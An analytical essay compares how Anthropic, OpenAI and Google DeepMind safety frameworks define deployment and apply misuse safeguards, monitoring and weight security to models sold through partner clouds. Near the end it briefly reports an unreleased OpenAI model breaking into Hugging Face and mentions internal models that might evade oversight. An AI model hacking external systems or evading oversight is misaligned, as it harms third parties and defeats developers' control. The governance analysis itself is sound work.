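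The policy's thresholds also do not include cyberattacks, the danger that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic said in the system card that its policy had not required it to withhold the model from general sale.

### Other wording that could reach a partner cloud

The phrase "product surfaces" is broad enough to include Bedrock. Version 3.4 contrasts product surfaces with less restricted internal tools, which suggests that the phrase means everything customers use. Anthropic's list of "access surfaces" for Opus 4.7 also includes three partner clouds. Under the policy, a developer should make a strong argument that access through product surfaces or stolen weights will not make people significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, and a developer that ignored a partner cloud would struggle to make that argument.

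But this standard is a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic expects to meet it for known chemical and biological weapons but does not guarantee that it will. The policy does require Risk Reports to discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds and, where applicable, whether it meets the recommended standards.

The recommendation becomes a commitment in one situation, when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic commits to then require a strong argument for safety along the lines of its industry recommendations, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

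Anthropic's policy is firmer on ASL-3 protections. For models past the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic "will maintain or improve on" those protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. It may change the details, but the measures must remain at least as robust. The quoted sentence is in a column headed "our plan as a company", which a footnote describes as a summary of commitments from elsewhere in the policy and related documents. It therefore reads as a commitment to a level of protection, with Anthropic free to choose how to provide it.

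That commitment's effect on partner clouds depends on the protections Anthropic had in 2025. The policy links to Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of the ASL-3 protections. In the longer report published with that announcement, Anthropic described its classifiers as consistent across environments and required partners to have equivalent security controls. If Anthropic must maintain what those statements describe, it could not let a partner switch off the classifiers without an equally strong replacement. This is the best argument that some of the old duty survives, but it depends on treating the report as part of the commitment, and the sentence stating the commitment does not mention partners.

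Under a more general rule in the policy, Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes or track and report noteworthy changes. It should also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. If a safeguard appears only in a Risk Report, Anthropic can therefore sometimes weaken it on one service, as long as it discloses the change.

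The Responsible Scaling Officer must still review major contracts, "e.g., deployment partnerships", for consistency with the policy. This binding governance commitment, carried over from version 2.2, is the only one of these provisions clearly written with partners in mind. However, the policy now contains much less that a contract could conflict with. Under version 2.2, a contract that prevented Anthropic from meeting its criteria on a partner's systems would have failed the review. Under version 3.4, the officer would have to rely mainly on the ASL-3 commitment and on whether the contract gives Anthropic enough information for its Risk Reports. The annual outside review still covers only the policy's main procedures, not the officer's judgements.

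Anthropic describes some contract terms outside the policy. In a July 2026 overview of its voluntary commitments, it wrote that vendors that "store, process, or host Anthropic data or infrastructure" must maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. A cloud company with a copy of Claude's weights could well be such a vendor. These terms resemble the 2023 contract requirement, but they cover only security, and Anthropic presents them as current practice rather than as a condition of releasing a model.

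The rewrite also changed the provisions relevant to the dispute over theft by a host's own staff. At the lowest weapons threshold, Anthropic now recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft", which does not clearly cover theft organised by a cloud company. At the threshold for automated research, it recommends much stronger security, but companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to defend their weights against one another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models, so under such a regime Anthropic would not have to defend its weights against them.

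### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic said when announcing the new framework that it would use it to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. A promise about partners that appears only in the voluntary policy may therefore fall outside the framework Anthropic uses to comply with California law.

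The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It also describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic has updated it at least once. Longterm Wiki lists a version from March 2026, and Anthropic had added harmful manipulation by July. Because the framework covers cyberattacks, it is more relevant than the Responsible Scaling Policy to the risk that made Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview.

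The Mythos Preview system card quotes the framework's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes more than 50 deaths from one incident or $1 billion in financial damage. The definition does not depend on which service supplied the model, so an attack planned with Claude on Bedrock would count the same as one planned with Claude on Anthropic's API.

Anthropic's summaries of the framework do not define deployment or mention cloud partners. The summaries are only short lists of topics, so these omissions are weak evidence about what the framework requires on a host's systems. SB 53 has its own definition of deployment, so Anthropic cannot narrow its duties under that law by choosing a different word.

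### What the August 2026 Risk Report disclosed

The Risk Report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026 covers the period up to 15 July, leaving the full 30-day gap before publication that version 3.4 allows. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the report also discusses two internal models, one of which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and meant only for use inside Anthropic.

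The report also contains evidence that a safeguard can work less well on one service than on others. Anthropic had introduced a defence against distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities. When Claude Fable 5 writes out reasoning between uses of software tools, a smaller model paraphrases it to make it less useful to a copier. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, recounts that a bug made this defence less effective on "one deployment surface" for a few days after the launch. That surface could have been a partner cloud or one of Anthropic's own services. Either way, this shows that Anthropic tracks at least some safeguards service by service, which it would need to do to assess a partner cloud properly.

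In a more serious lapse within its own operations, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such filters are a central part of the ASL-3 protections, although these exchanges were not sales through a partner cloud, and contractors are easier to identify than ordinary customers. On Bedrock, where Anthropic cannot see the prompts or answers, it would depend more on the host to notice a similar failure.

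## OpenAI: models that OpenAI has deployed externally

In 2023 OpenAI defined deployment broadly enough to include sales through Microsoft's cloud, but its two current frameworks do not define the word. The newer one, published in May 2026, covers models "that OpenAI has deployed externally", so it covers a model that Microsoft runs and sells only if OpenAI counts as the deployer. The wording mostly suggests that OpenAI does. But neither framework mentions Microsoft or explains how OpenAI would get a host to apply the safeguards.

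### The 2023 definition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines deployment "in this case" as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact" in a footnote. Despite the words "in this case", the definition presumably applies throughout the framework and not just to one sentence, because the footnote explains three terms that all occur in the framework's central thesis, which is about determining when development and deployment are safe.

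Supplying a model to a cloud company that sells it counts as releasing it for external impact, whichever company runs the machines. A trial with a few selected customers also counts, but use by OpenAI's own staff does not. Anthropic's policy of the same year covered internal use as well.

OpenAI scored each model's risk from "low" to "critical", before and after safeguards. Only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards could be deployed, and the rule did not specify who had to deploy them. OpenAI planned to measure the second score by testing the model with safeguards in place. If a partner cloud such as Microsoft's Azure used different filters, a score measured with OpenAI's filters would not describe the risk there. OpenAI did not commit to scoring each service separately.

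Partners appear only once, in a list of measures that OpenAI might take to reduce risk. The list includes "alerting distribution partners", but OpenAI did not commit to doing so. Three months earlier, Anthropic had promised to bind its distribution partners by contract to similar safeguards.

Another passage could have mattered more on Azure, though it too described only what OpenAI's security standard "might require". If a model was high-risk before safeguards, OpenAI might make it available only in restricted environments, with technical controls "that allow us to moderate the model's capabilities". "Us" is OpenAI, so a host's service would fit this description only if OpenAI had some control over it.

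### Which deployments version 2 covers

Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the footnote and did not replace it. Instead, OpenAI listed examples of the deployments that the framework covers:

- every frontier model "that we plan to deploy externally"
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
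- any significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions that makes OpenAI's reports on it "no longer reasonably applicable"
- updates and smaller derived models with unexpectedly large gains in capability.

The reports are a Capabilities Report, which gives the test results, and a Safeguards Report. The Safeguards Report describes how a given deployment could lead to severe harm, which safeguards address that harm and how much risk remains. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which OpenAI's board can reverse. The advisory group also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear.

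A limited release on Azure counts as deploying a model "externally". OpenAI's wording therefore avoids the gap in Anthropic's current policy, where a model that only selected customers can use is neither clearly public nor clearly internal.

Version 2 also makes the deployment, rather than the model, the unit of assessment, so a model could have one deployment on OpenAI's API and another on Azure. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards "across different deployments", so most new deployments should need few additional ones. OpenAI could reuse its safeguards for the Azure deployment only if they existed there, or if Microsoft had equally effective ones.

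The central duty is again written without naming who must carry it out. Models at the High threshold must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk "before they are deployed". For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI requires the misuse safeguards "before external deployment".

### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, which explains how the company complies with California's and the European Union's rules on advanced AI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks, so both frameworks apply.

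OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to covered models "that OpenAI has deployed externally", and in some cases to internally deployed ones that might evade oversight. The quoted phrase is better read as describing which models the framework covers than as limiting its duties to the period after release, because OpenAI also promises to evaluate models in scope "before deployment".

OpenAI considers a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards. Selling a model through other companies' clouds is part of that strategy, so OpenAI should take those clouds into account. OpenAI also tailors safeguards to the deployment "as appropriate", which gives it some freedom. It could use that phrase to justify extra precautions on a host's service or to accept different ones.

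Some other passages fit OpenAI's own services better than partner clouds. For models subject to EU law, OpenAI will update its risk report if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. Its examples, which are not exhaustive, include a riskier integration "into OpenAI's systems" but not one into Microsoft's. OpenAI also lists the ways it might learn of a safety incident, including automated monitoring, complaints from users, regulators and the press. The list doesn't include a warning from a cloud host, but OpenAI plans for incidents that "external actors" discover.

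OpenAI promises encryption, monitoring and access controls for "unreleased model weights". This probably means weights that OpenAI hasn't published for anyone to download, which would include those of a model sold on Azure. If it meant only the weights of models not yet on sale, the promise would end on launch day, just as hosts began to receive copies. A thief would gain as much from Microsoft's copy as from OpenAI's.

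Harmful manipulation, such as using a model to sway an election through influence operations, is the risk whose control depends most on the company hosting the model. OpenAI thinks monitoring after deployment may address this risk better than testing beforehand, and on Azure, Microsoft would do that monitoring.

### Who deploys a model that Microsoft serves

The argument that Microsoft deploys the OpenAI models on Azure starts with OpenAI's wording, which is "that OpenAI has deployed externally" rather than "models that are available externally". If deploying means operating a service, Microsoft is the deployer on Azure, because it runs the model, contracts with the customer, screens the traffic and can suspend the account.

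OpenAI's set of policy proposals, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, also uses the word in a way that supports this reading. It distinguishes model developers from "inference providers", which host and run models, and from "deployers", which serve models or applications to end users. OpenAI wants governments to require each of them to secure "the systems they control". In those terms, when an OpenAI model is offered on Azure, OpenAI is the developer, Microsoft is the inference provider, and the deployer is either Microsoft or the customer that builds an application on the model.

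However, those terms do not fit the frameworks well. When a company builds an application on OpenAI's own API, that company serves the end users, and OpenAI is arguably only the inference provider. If the frameworks used "deploy" in that sense, OpenAI might not count as having deployed its models through its own API, which is one of the main routes the frameworks exist to cover.

Version 2 contains better evidence that OpenAI is the deployer. It gives "releasing weights" as an example of a change in deployment conditions. Other people then run the model on their own machines, yet OpenAI still treats this as a deployment that its framework covers. OpenAI can therefore deploy a model without running the service, and giving Microsoft a copy under contract is a smaller step than giving one to everybody.

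OpenAI's descriptions of its role support the same conclusion. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was excited "to give AWS customers access" when it announced its models on Amazon's cloud. The governance framework names OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, with no exception for models that customers buy from a partner cloud.

The phrase "non-OpenAI deployments" in version 2 probably means other developers' deployments rather than OpenAI models on Azure, in which case it does not count against this. OpenAI judges the risks of its own deployments against a baseline set by the risks of non-OpenAI ones. If Azure were one of them, weak safeguards there would raise the baseline and make a risky release by OpenAI look less significant. But OpenAI says it will look for "public evidence" of the safeguards on those models, which would be an odd way to learn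 about its own. The next section of the framework is also about other developers releasing dangerous systems.

In most cases the governance framework covers the model on either reading, because it defines its scope by model rather than by service. Once OpenAI has released a model in ChatGPT or on its own API, it has deployed that model externally, and its assessment should include risks from use elsewhere. The reading matters when a host offers a model that OpenAI doesn't, or offers one before OpenAI does.

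### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft was using GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in February 2023, about five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was meant to review new models for major risks before public release.

In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Microsoft might have acted without the board's approval even earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval for the test, and said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after learning of it. The Optimist, Keach Hagey's 2025 book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives a similar account,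 in which one of OpenAI's directors heard about the test from an employee.

Microsoft at first denied the report and said that the tests in India had not used any OpenAI model, but it later corrected this. Bing had run small tests that included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

The test took place a year before OpenAI had a safety framework, so it did not breach one. But it shows the limits of treating OpenAI as the deployer of every model on Microsoft's services. OpenAI chooses to release a model through Azure when it agrees to let Microsoft sell it there. It is harder to say that "OpenAI has deployed" a model that Microsoft tests on the public without the agreed review. Such a model might fall outside the scope of the governance framework until OpenAI released it too.

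A joint board with the power to stop either company could close that gap. OpenAI doesn't mention such a board in any of its three framework texts, and Microsoft has no role in the Safety Advisory Group's process. The texts therefore don't show whether Microsoft still needs anyone's approval to test an OpenAI model on the public.

### How the safeguards would work on Azure

OpenAI presents the misuse safeguards in version 2 as examples rather than a checklist. For each plausible route to severe harm, it must be able to claim at least one of three things: that users cannot get the dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before the harm becomes unacceptable, or that the people with access will not misuse the model.

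Refusal training supports the claim that users cannot get dangerous help. Both it and filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data shape the model's weights, and Microsoft's copy has the same weights. Other measures on OpenAI's list require the host to act. Activation steering, for example, changes the model's internal processing while it runs, so Microsoft's software would have to apply it. Customers can also weaken refusals by fine-tuning a model (training it further on their own data), and version 2 lists enabling fine-tuning as a change that can reopen a review.

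OpenAI can have experts attack a model once to test its refusals for all services. It also proposes to judge refusals by how many jailbreaks monitoring and user reports reveal. Microsoft would have to supply most of the monitoring results and user reports for Azure.

**Monitoring** is not transferred with a model's weights. OpenAI's examples of it are automatic blocking, human investigators and smaller models that detect harmful requests. On Azure, Microsoft's systems and staff do this work, perhaps as well as OpenAI does. But OpenAI proposes to measure success by how fast its teams detect and act on misuse in production, and by how long it takes to fix a known jailbreak. It can't calculate either figure for Azure without Microsoft's data.

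Azure customers whom Microsoft has approved for modified abuse monitoring are a harder case, because no person reviews their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI's claim about monitoring relies on "a combination of automated and human detection and enforcement", so OpenAI could not make it for these customers as written. It would have to argue that the model's refusals are strong enough on their own, or that Microsoft approves only trustworthy customers. The second argument would depend on how carefully Microsoft checks applicants.

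Microsoft also controls **account enforcement**. OpenAI gives the example of blocking users and organisations that break "our usage policies", and also lists identity checks good enough to stop a banned user from returning under new accounts. To keep banned users off both services, the companies would have to tell each other whom they had banned, and version 2 does not provide for that.

**Access controls** are partly up to OpenAI, which can decide when a host receives a model and, presumably by contract, which customers may use it. The host has to check identities and enforce rate limits, unless OpenAI approves each customer. These controls matter most for models that are dangerous if the wrong people use them, such as the cybersecurity model GPT-5.6 Cyber, which Amazon offers only to eligible customers.

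**Weight security** is the only item that OpenAI words as a requirement. For models at the High threshold, "access must be strictly limited", with multi-factor authentication, logging, encryption, data-centre security and independent audits. OpenAI doesn't specify who must limit access, so that sentence could apply to a copy of the weights anywhere. Other sentences are about OpenAI's own organisation, such as the one requiring "employees" to log in from managed devices. OpenAI comes closest to mentioning a host when it promises "continuous vetting and monitoring of third-party suppliers", in a paragraph about the software supply chain. Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections stated more directly that partners must have equivalent security controls.

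If Microsoft's copy of the weights were poorly protected, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that it had met its own standard, because a thief could run that copy with no monitoring. But OpenAI has not published a commitment to inspect Microsoft's security or to withhold the weights if that security is inadequate. Microsoft has its own framework, which may cover the same copy.

### Other clouds that sell OpenAI's models

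Microsoft is no longer the only partner cloud that offers OpenAI's closed models. The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* connects the change to a February 2026 partnership between OpenAI and Amazon, worth up to $50 billion, which raised legal concerns at Microsoft about its exclusive rights. Microsoft and OpenAI ended the exclusivity on 27 April, and Amazon began a limited preview on Bedrock the next day. The preview included GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 to follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026).

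AWS's *GPT-5.5* gives 1 June as the model's launch date on Bedrock. The Decoder's *OpenAI models now available on Amazon Web Services* reported that AWS at first offered OpenAI's models only in US regions, including its cloud for government customers. Customers pay the same prices as on OpenAI's own API, and their spending counts towards existing commitments to AWS. When customers use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through AWS, its requests also go through Bedrock. Amazon later made the whole GPT-5.6 family generally available. By October, Google's cloud also had a private preview of OpenAI's models.

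Version 2's rule about changed deployment conditions may apply to these launches. OpenAI's examples of such changes are fine-tuning, releasing weights and significant new features. Adding a new host resembles releasing weights because another company receives a copy of them. In an appendix, OpenAI lists "releasing weights" among the forms of access it might vary "across actors", which suggests that the phrase can include giving them to one trusted company.

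A new review is necessary only if the change makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable". If OpenAI's Safeguards Report for GPT-5.5 relied on OpenAI's own classifiers and account bans, it would not apply to a service without them, and moving to Bedrock should have prompted a new report. The existing report might still be adequate if it already allowed for partner clouds, or if AWS agreed to run OpenAI's classifiers. Amazon's announcement for GPT-5.6 lists OpenAI's misuse classifiers among the safeguards, which is some evidence that OpenAI did not leave safeguards entirely to AWS. OpenAI has not published its Safeguards Reports, so outsiders cannot check what it assumed about hosts.

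Version 2 also commits OpenAI to little if a safeguard fails later. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it does not commit to withdrawing the model. Meanwhile, AWS plans to keep GPT-5.5 available until at least June 2027.

### Changes since August 2026

OpenAI is now rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced this on 18 August because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

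On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, still citing the April 2025 framework as the basis. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as still in progress. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for version 2 since.

Because of the delay, the framework still has no standard for judging a partner cloud's safeguards for Critical models, the most dangerous category. In version 2, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. It instead set out the safeguards for Astra in the September announcement.

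Some of OpenAI's newer safeguards would also need active help from the host. Constantin describes a monitoring system that examines the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one) and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It increases the computing needed by about 20%. OpenAI introduced it for training and for Astra's use of tools, not for partner clouds. For it to work on Bedrock, AWS would have to build it into the software that runs the model, and someone would have to pay for the extra computing.

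OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is the company's latest account of its safeguards, though it isn't a new framework. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Adding a second or third cloud does not begin a new stage, so it would not trigger a review even if the new host had weaker safeguards. The only published rule that might still require one is the rule on changed conditions in version 2.

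EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI monitors its models across "most internal and external uses", including all internal uses that involve tools. The word "most" allows for unmonitored services such as Azure, where OpenAI cannot see the traffic.

Investigations after release face the same obstacle. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for people who misuse its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or who copy the models' abilities. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a main advantage of these investigations is that they can combine evidence from several accounts. An attacker who split a project between OpenAI's API, Azure and Bedrock would leave part of the evidence with each company, and OpenAI could connect the parts only if the hosts shared what they found.

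## Google DeepMind: releases to entities outside Google

Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's current frameworks, Google DeepMind's defines external deployment. The definition depends on who receives a model, so it would cover Google DeepMind's Gemini models on any company's cloud. The safeguards are harder to apply on other companies' clouds, because several of them require someone to see the traffic or control the accounts, and the security measures Google describes are for its own infrastructure.

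The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, published on 17 April. It was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026), and Google DeepMind's safety page lists nothing later.

### Who receives the model

In the glossary, Google defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google". They include everything from small private releases to general release to the public. Internal deployments are releases restricted to Google employees. Google also singles out one type within each group:

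- Low-risk external deployments are "small scale and private releases" restricted to particular outside groups or organisations.
- High-risk internal deployments are uses by employees that could make severe threats possible, such as automating AI research or building Google's internal security infrastructure.

Limited releases are therefore external, which avoids the gap between public and internal models in Anthropic's current policy.

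The definition of external deployment does not depend on who runs the service, bills the customer or owns the machines. It also covers more than API access, since Google refers in the framework to the "open release of model weights". If Google gave a cloud company a copy of Gemini to sell, that company would itself be an outside entity that had received a release. External deployment would then arguably begin when the copy arrived, before any customer could use it, and Google's checks would be due by then.

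It is not clear whether "entity outside of Google" includes contractors working for Google, who are not employees, or Waymo, a separate company that shares Google's parent, Alphabet. The phrase does cover partner clouds, because a company such as Amazon is plainly outside Google.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had no glossary and used "external deployment" without explaining it. But Google wrote in it that "small scale and private deployments" might pose less risk than public ones, so it already regarded private releases as deployments. The glossary added in version 3.1 mostly confirmed what readers could already infer. Version 3.1 also made a larger change by adding an exception for low-risk external releases.

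### Gemini on Google's cloud and on other machines

Selling access to Gemini on Google's own cloud is clearly external deployment, because the customers are outside Google even though the model stays on Google's machines. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists Vertex AI as a distribution channel alongside the Gemini app and API. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the card for a later model, lists the Agent Platform. The card also states that "downstream providers", companies that build products on Gemini, get access through an API under Google's terms. These companies are also outside Google, whoever uses their products.

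The framework covers only Google's own models, since its glossary compares a frontier model's abilities with those of "other Google models". Claude on Vertex AI is therefore out of scope.

Every channel on the 3.7 Flash card is a Google service. Three hypothetical arrangements show how the definition would work elsewhere.

If another cloud company sold Gemini to its customers, it might forward their prompts to Google or run its own copy of the model. Google could apply its usual filters to forwarded prompts but might not know who the customers were. Both arrangements are external deployments, but Google would have far more control if it ran the model itself.

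Google Distributed Cloud runs Google's cloud services at a customer's own site. If a hospital used it to run Gemini, that would also be external deployment, because the hospital would be using the model even though Google supplied the system. Google's ability to monitor that use would depend on whether the machines were connected to the internet. If they weren't, Google would see no prompts unless someone brought it the records.

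Finally, a partner might license Gemini and run it on its own servers. This would be an external release even if only the partner's staff used the model. The partner might also train the model further. Google treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run, so the partner's version would probably still count as the model Google had assessed. Google typically checks for new capabilities after a round of further training, but it could not check the partner's version without the partner's cooperation.

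The definition is less useful if Google rents another company's machines so its own staff can use Gemini. This counts as internal deployment because only Google employees receive the model, even though a copy of the weights is on the other company's premises. Classifying deployments by who receives the model helps identify who might misuse it, but does little to identify where the weights could be stolen.

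### The steps for a model that could be misused

Google's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant but not severe". The misuse thresholds concern cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only the weapons category has both types of level. A model reaches the critical level for weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

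The table sets out Google's process for these risks and what each step would require from a host running its own copy of Gemini.

| Step | What Google does | What it would need from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Capability assessment | Tests the model before its first external deployment | Nothing |
| Safeguards within the model | Trains it to refuse dangerous requests | Nothing, unless the host can retrain it |
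| Safeguards around the model | May monitor use, detect and fix jailbreaks, verify users and act against accounts | Access to traffic and accounts, or the host's own safeguards |
| Residual risk assessment | Tests the safeguards and estimates the remaining risk | Details of the host's safeguards and any record of misuse |
| Review before release | Decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Nothing further |
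| Monitoring after release | May revise its assessment and safeguards | Continuing reports of misuse and incidents |

Google's capability assessment applies to the model rather than the service, so a model Google has already launched would not need a new assessment when another cloud begins selling it. Google reassesses later versions only if they have become more capable in a way that could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk, and adding a host does not make a model more capable. Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, a change in deployment conditions can be enough to require new reports.

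The later steps depend more on the service. Once a model has reached a misuse threshold, external deployments "take place only after" Google has found the remaining risk acceptable. In version 3.0, Google asked whether it had sufficiently reduced the increase in the likelihood of severe harm, and version 3.1 adds that this is the increase "from the proposed external deployment". The added words suggest that a launch on another company's cloud needs its own decision, or at least an earlier decision that took that cloud into account. As with OpenAI's reports, a decision that relied on the developer's own account bans would not apply to a host's service.

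The factors that Google could consider include the chance that someone will circumvent, deactivate or subvert its safeguards. For example, a host might be able to switch off a filter. Google could also consider the capabilities and safeguards of other developers' public models. If a rival's model was equally dangerous and less protected, Google could argue that its own release added little risk, and could use this argument to excuse weak safeguards on a partner cloud.

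Google does not commit to monitoring every service. It writes that its safeguards "may include" monitoring, so it could decide that a model's refusals were strong enough alone, for instance on the hospital's disconnected machines. But if Google's case for release relied on monitoring, someone would have to do it. Google does not log every customer's suspicious prompts even on its own cloud. On another company's cloud, it would need the host's help, and the framework does not mention hosts or contracts with them.

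After release, Google's assessments and safeguards "may be updated" in response to monitoring and incidents. Google sets no deadline for these updates and does not commit to withdrawing a model. If a partner held its own copy of a model, the partner would have to install any update, whether a new safeguard that ran outside the model or a newly trained version of it.

Google considers misuse by insiders separately and judges that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are sufficient for the misuse thresholds. That judgement does not automatically apply to a host's engineers, whom Google may not have vetted. Their use of the model would be part of an external deployment because they work outside Google. Google should therefore consider it when assessing that deployment.

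### The exception for low-risk releases

A footnote in version 3.1 allows Google to skip the capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, "e.g. to a small number of trusted testers", but only if the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable "even if the model has reached" a threshold. Google must also have a safety case, an argument for why severe risk is acceptably low, "where a [Critical Capability Level] has been reached".

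The reference to a safety case is puzzling, because without an assessment Google might not know whether the model had reached a critical level. Google might need a safety case only if it already had evidence that the model had reached one, perhaps from an earlier version. Or it might have to assume that every untested model it releases this way has reached a critical level, and make a safety case for each. The words "even if" support the second reading, under which Google could skip the testing but would still have to show that the release would be safe if the model were dangerous.

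A small private release through a partner could qualify. If another cloud company offered an untested Gemini model to ten selected hospitals, the release would be small, private and restricted to particular organisations. The definition doesn't require Google to run the service. If the host held a copy of the model, it would be an eleventh recipient, and Google would have to consider what the host's staff could do with that copy. Google doesn't define "small scale", so it is unclear whether a release to a hundred hospitals would still qualify, or whether Google would count organisations or individual users.

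The footnote also makes the main rule ambiguous, because that rule requires an assessment before the "first external deployment". If the first external deployment went to the ten hospitals and the footnote exempted it, a later general release would not be the first, and the rule could be read as never requiring Google to assess the model. Google surely doesn't intend this. The sensible reading is that the assessment is due before the first release the exception does not cover, but the text would be clearer if it said so.

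Google alone makes the decision. It does not identify the "appropriate governance function", and its section on governance is one short paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and escalation procedures. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, criticises Google for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The commentary welcomes the new lower thresholds and stricter security, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. For example, Google might involve outside experts but does not commit to when or how. These weaknesses matter more for the exception than for an ordinary launch, because the decision replaces the test results that an outsider might otherwise ask to see.

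### Google's limited releases in autumn 2026

Google gives selected organisations early access to some models through its Fairwind Program for cyber defence. The programme had more than 650 partners when it launched on 2 September (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). At the end of September, Google released Gemini 4 Argon first to trusted defenders, without its cyber guardrails (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Gemini 4 Carbon also went to Fairwind defenders first, on 28 October (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

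All of these releases were external under the glossary. It is less clear whether they were also low-risk. They were private, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on applicants, strong authentication and a rule that only internal security teams may use the cyber model. But a release to 650 organisations is hard to call "small scale" when the footnote's example is a few trusted testers. Google may have given a particular model to only some of those organisations.

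Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments of Argon against the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, along with a section on Fairwind. The report is dated October, after the first defenders got access, but Google could have finished the tests before it published them, so the publication date does not establish whether it used the exception. Less information was available about Carbon at first. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index whose latest entry is dated 5 November, has no card for the model, which defenders had received eight days before that date.

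The framework does not require Google to publish an assessment before a release, or disclose that it skipped one. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aim[s]" to inform the appropriate government authorities. Google had already been criticized over disclosure in April 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report and had not answered questions about whether government evaluators had received the model.

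Fairwind's terms would rule out a partner cloud for these models, because Google does not let participants "share, redistribute, or sell access" to them. Applications go through the applicant's Google Cloud account team. Google has thus kept its riskiest early releases on a route it controls, but the ban on sharing and resale is a condition of this one programme, and the framework's exception contains no such restriction.

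### Protecting a copy that Google does not hold

Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for models at the critical levels for misuse. This level adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to the second of RAND's levels of protection for model weights. Google's examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access, teams dedicated to insider risk and round-the-clock incident response. Google recommends Level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research and Level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of its research teams.

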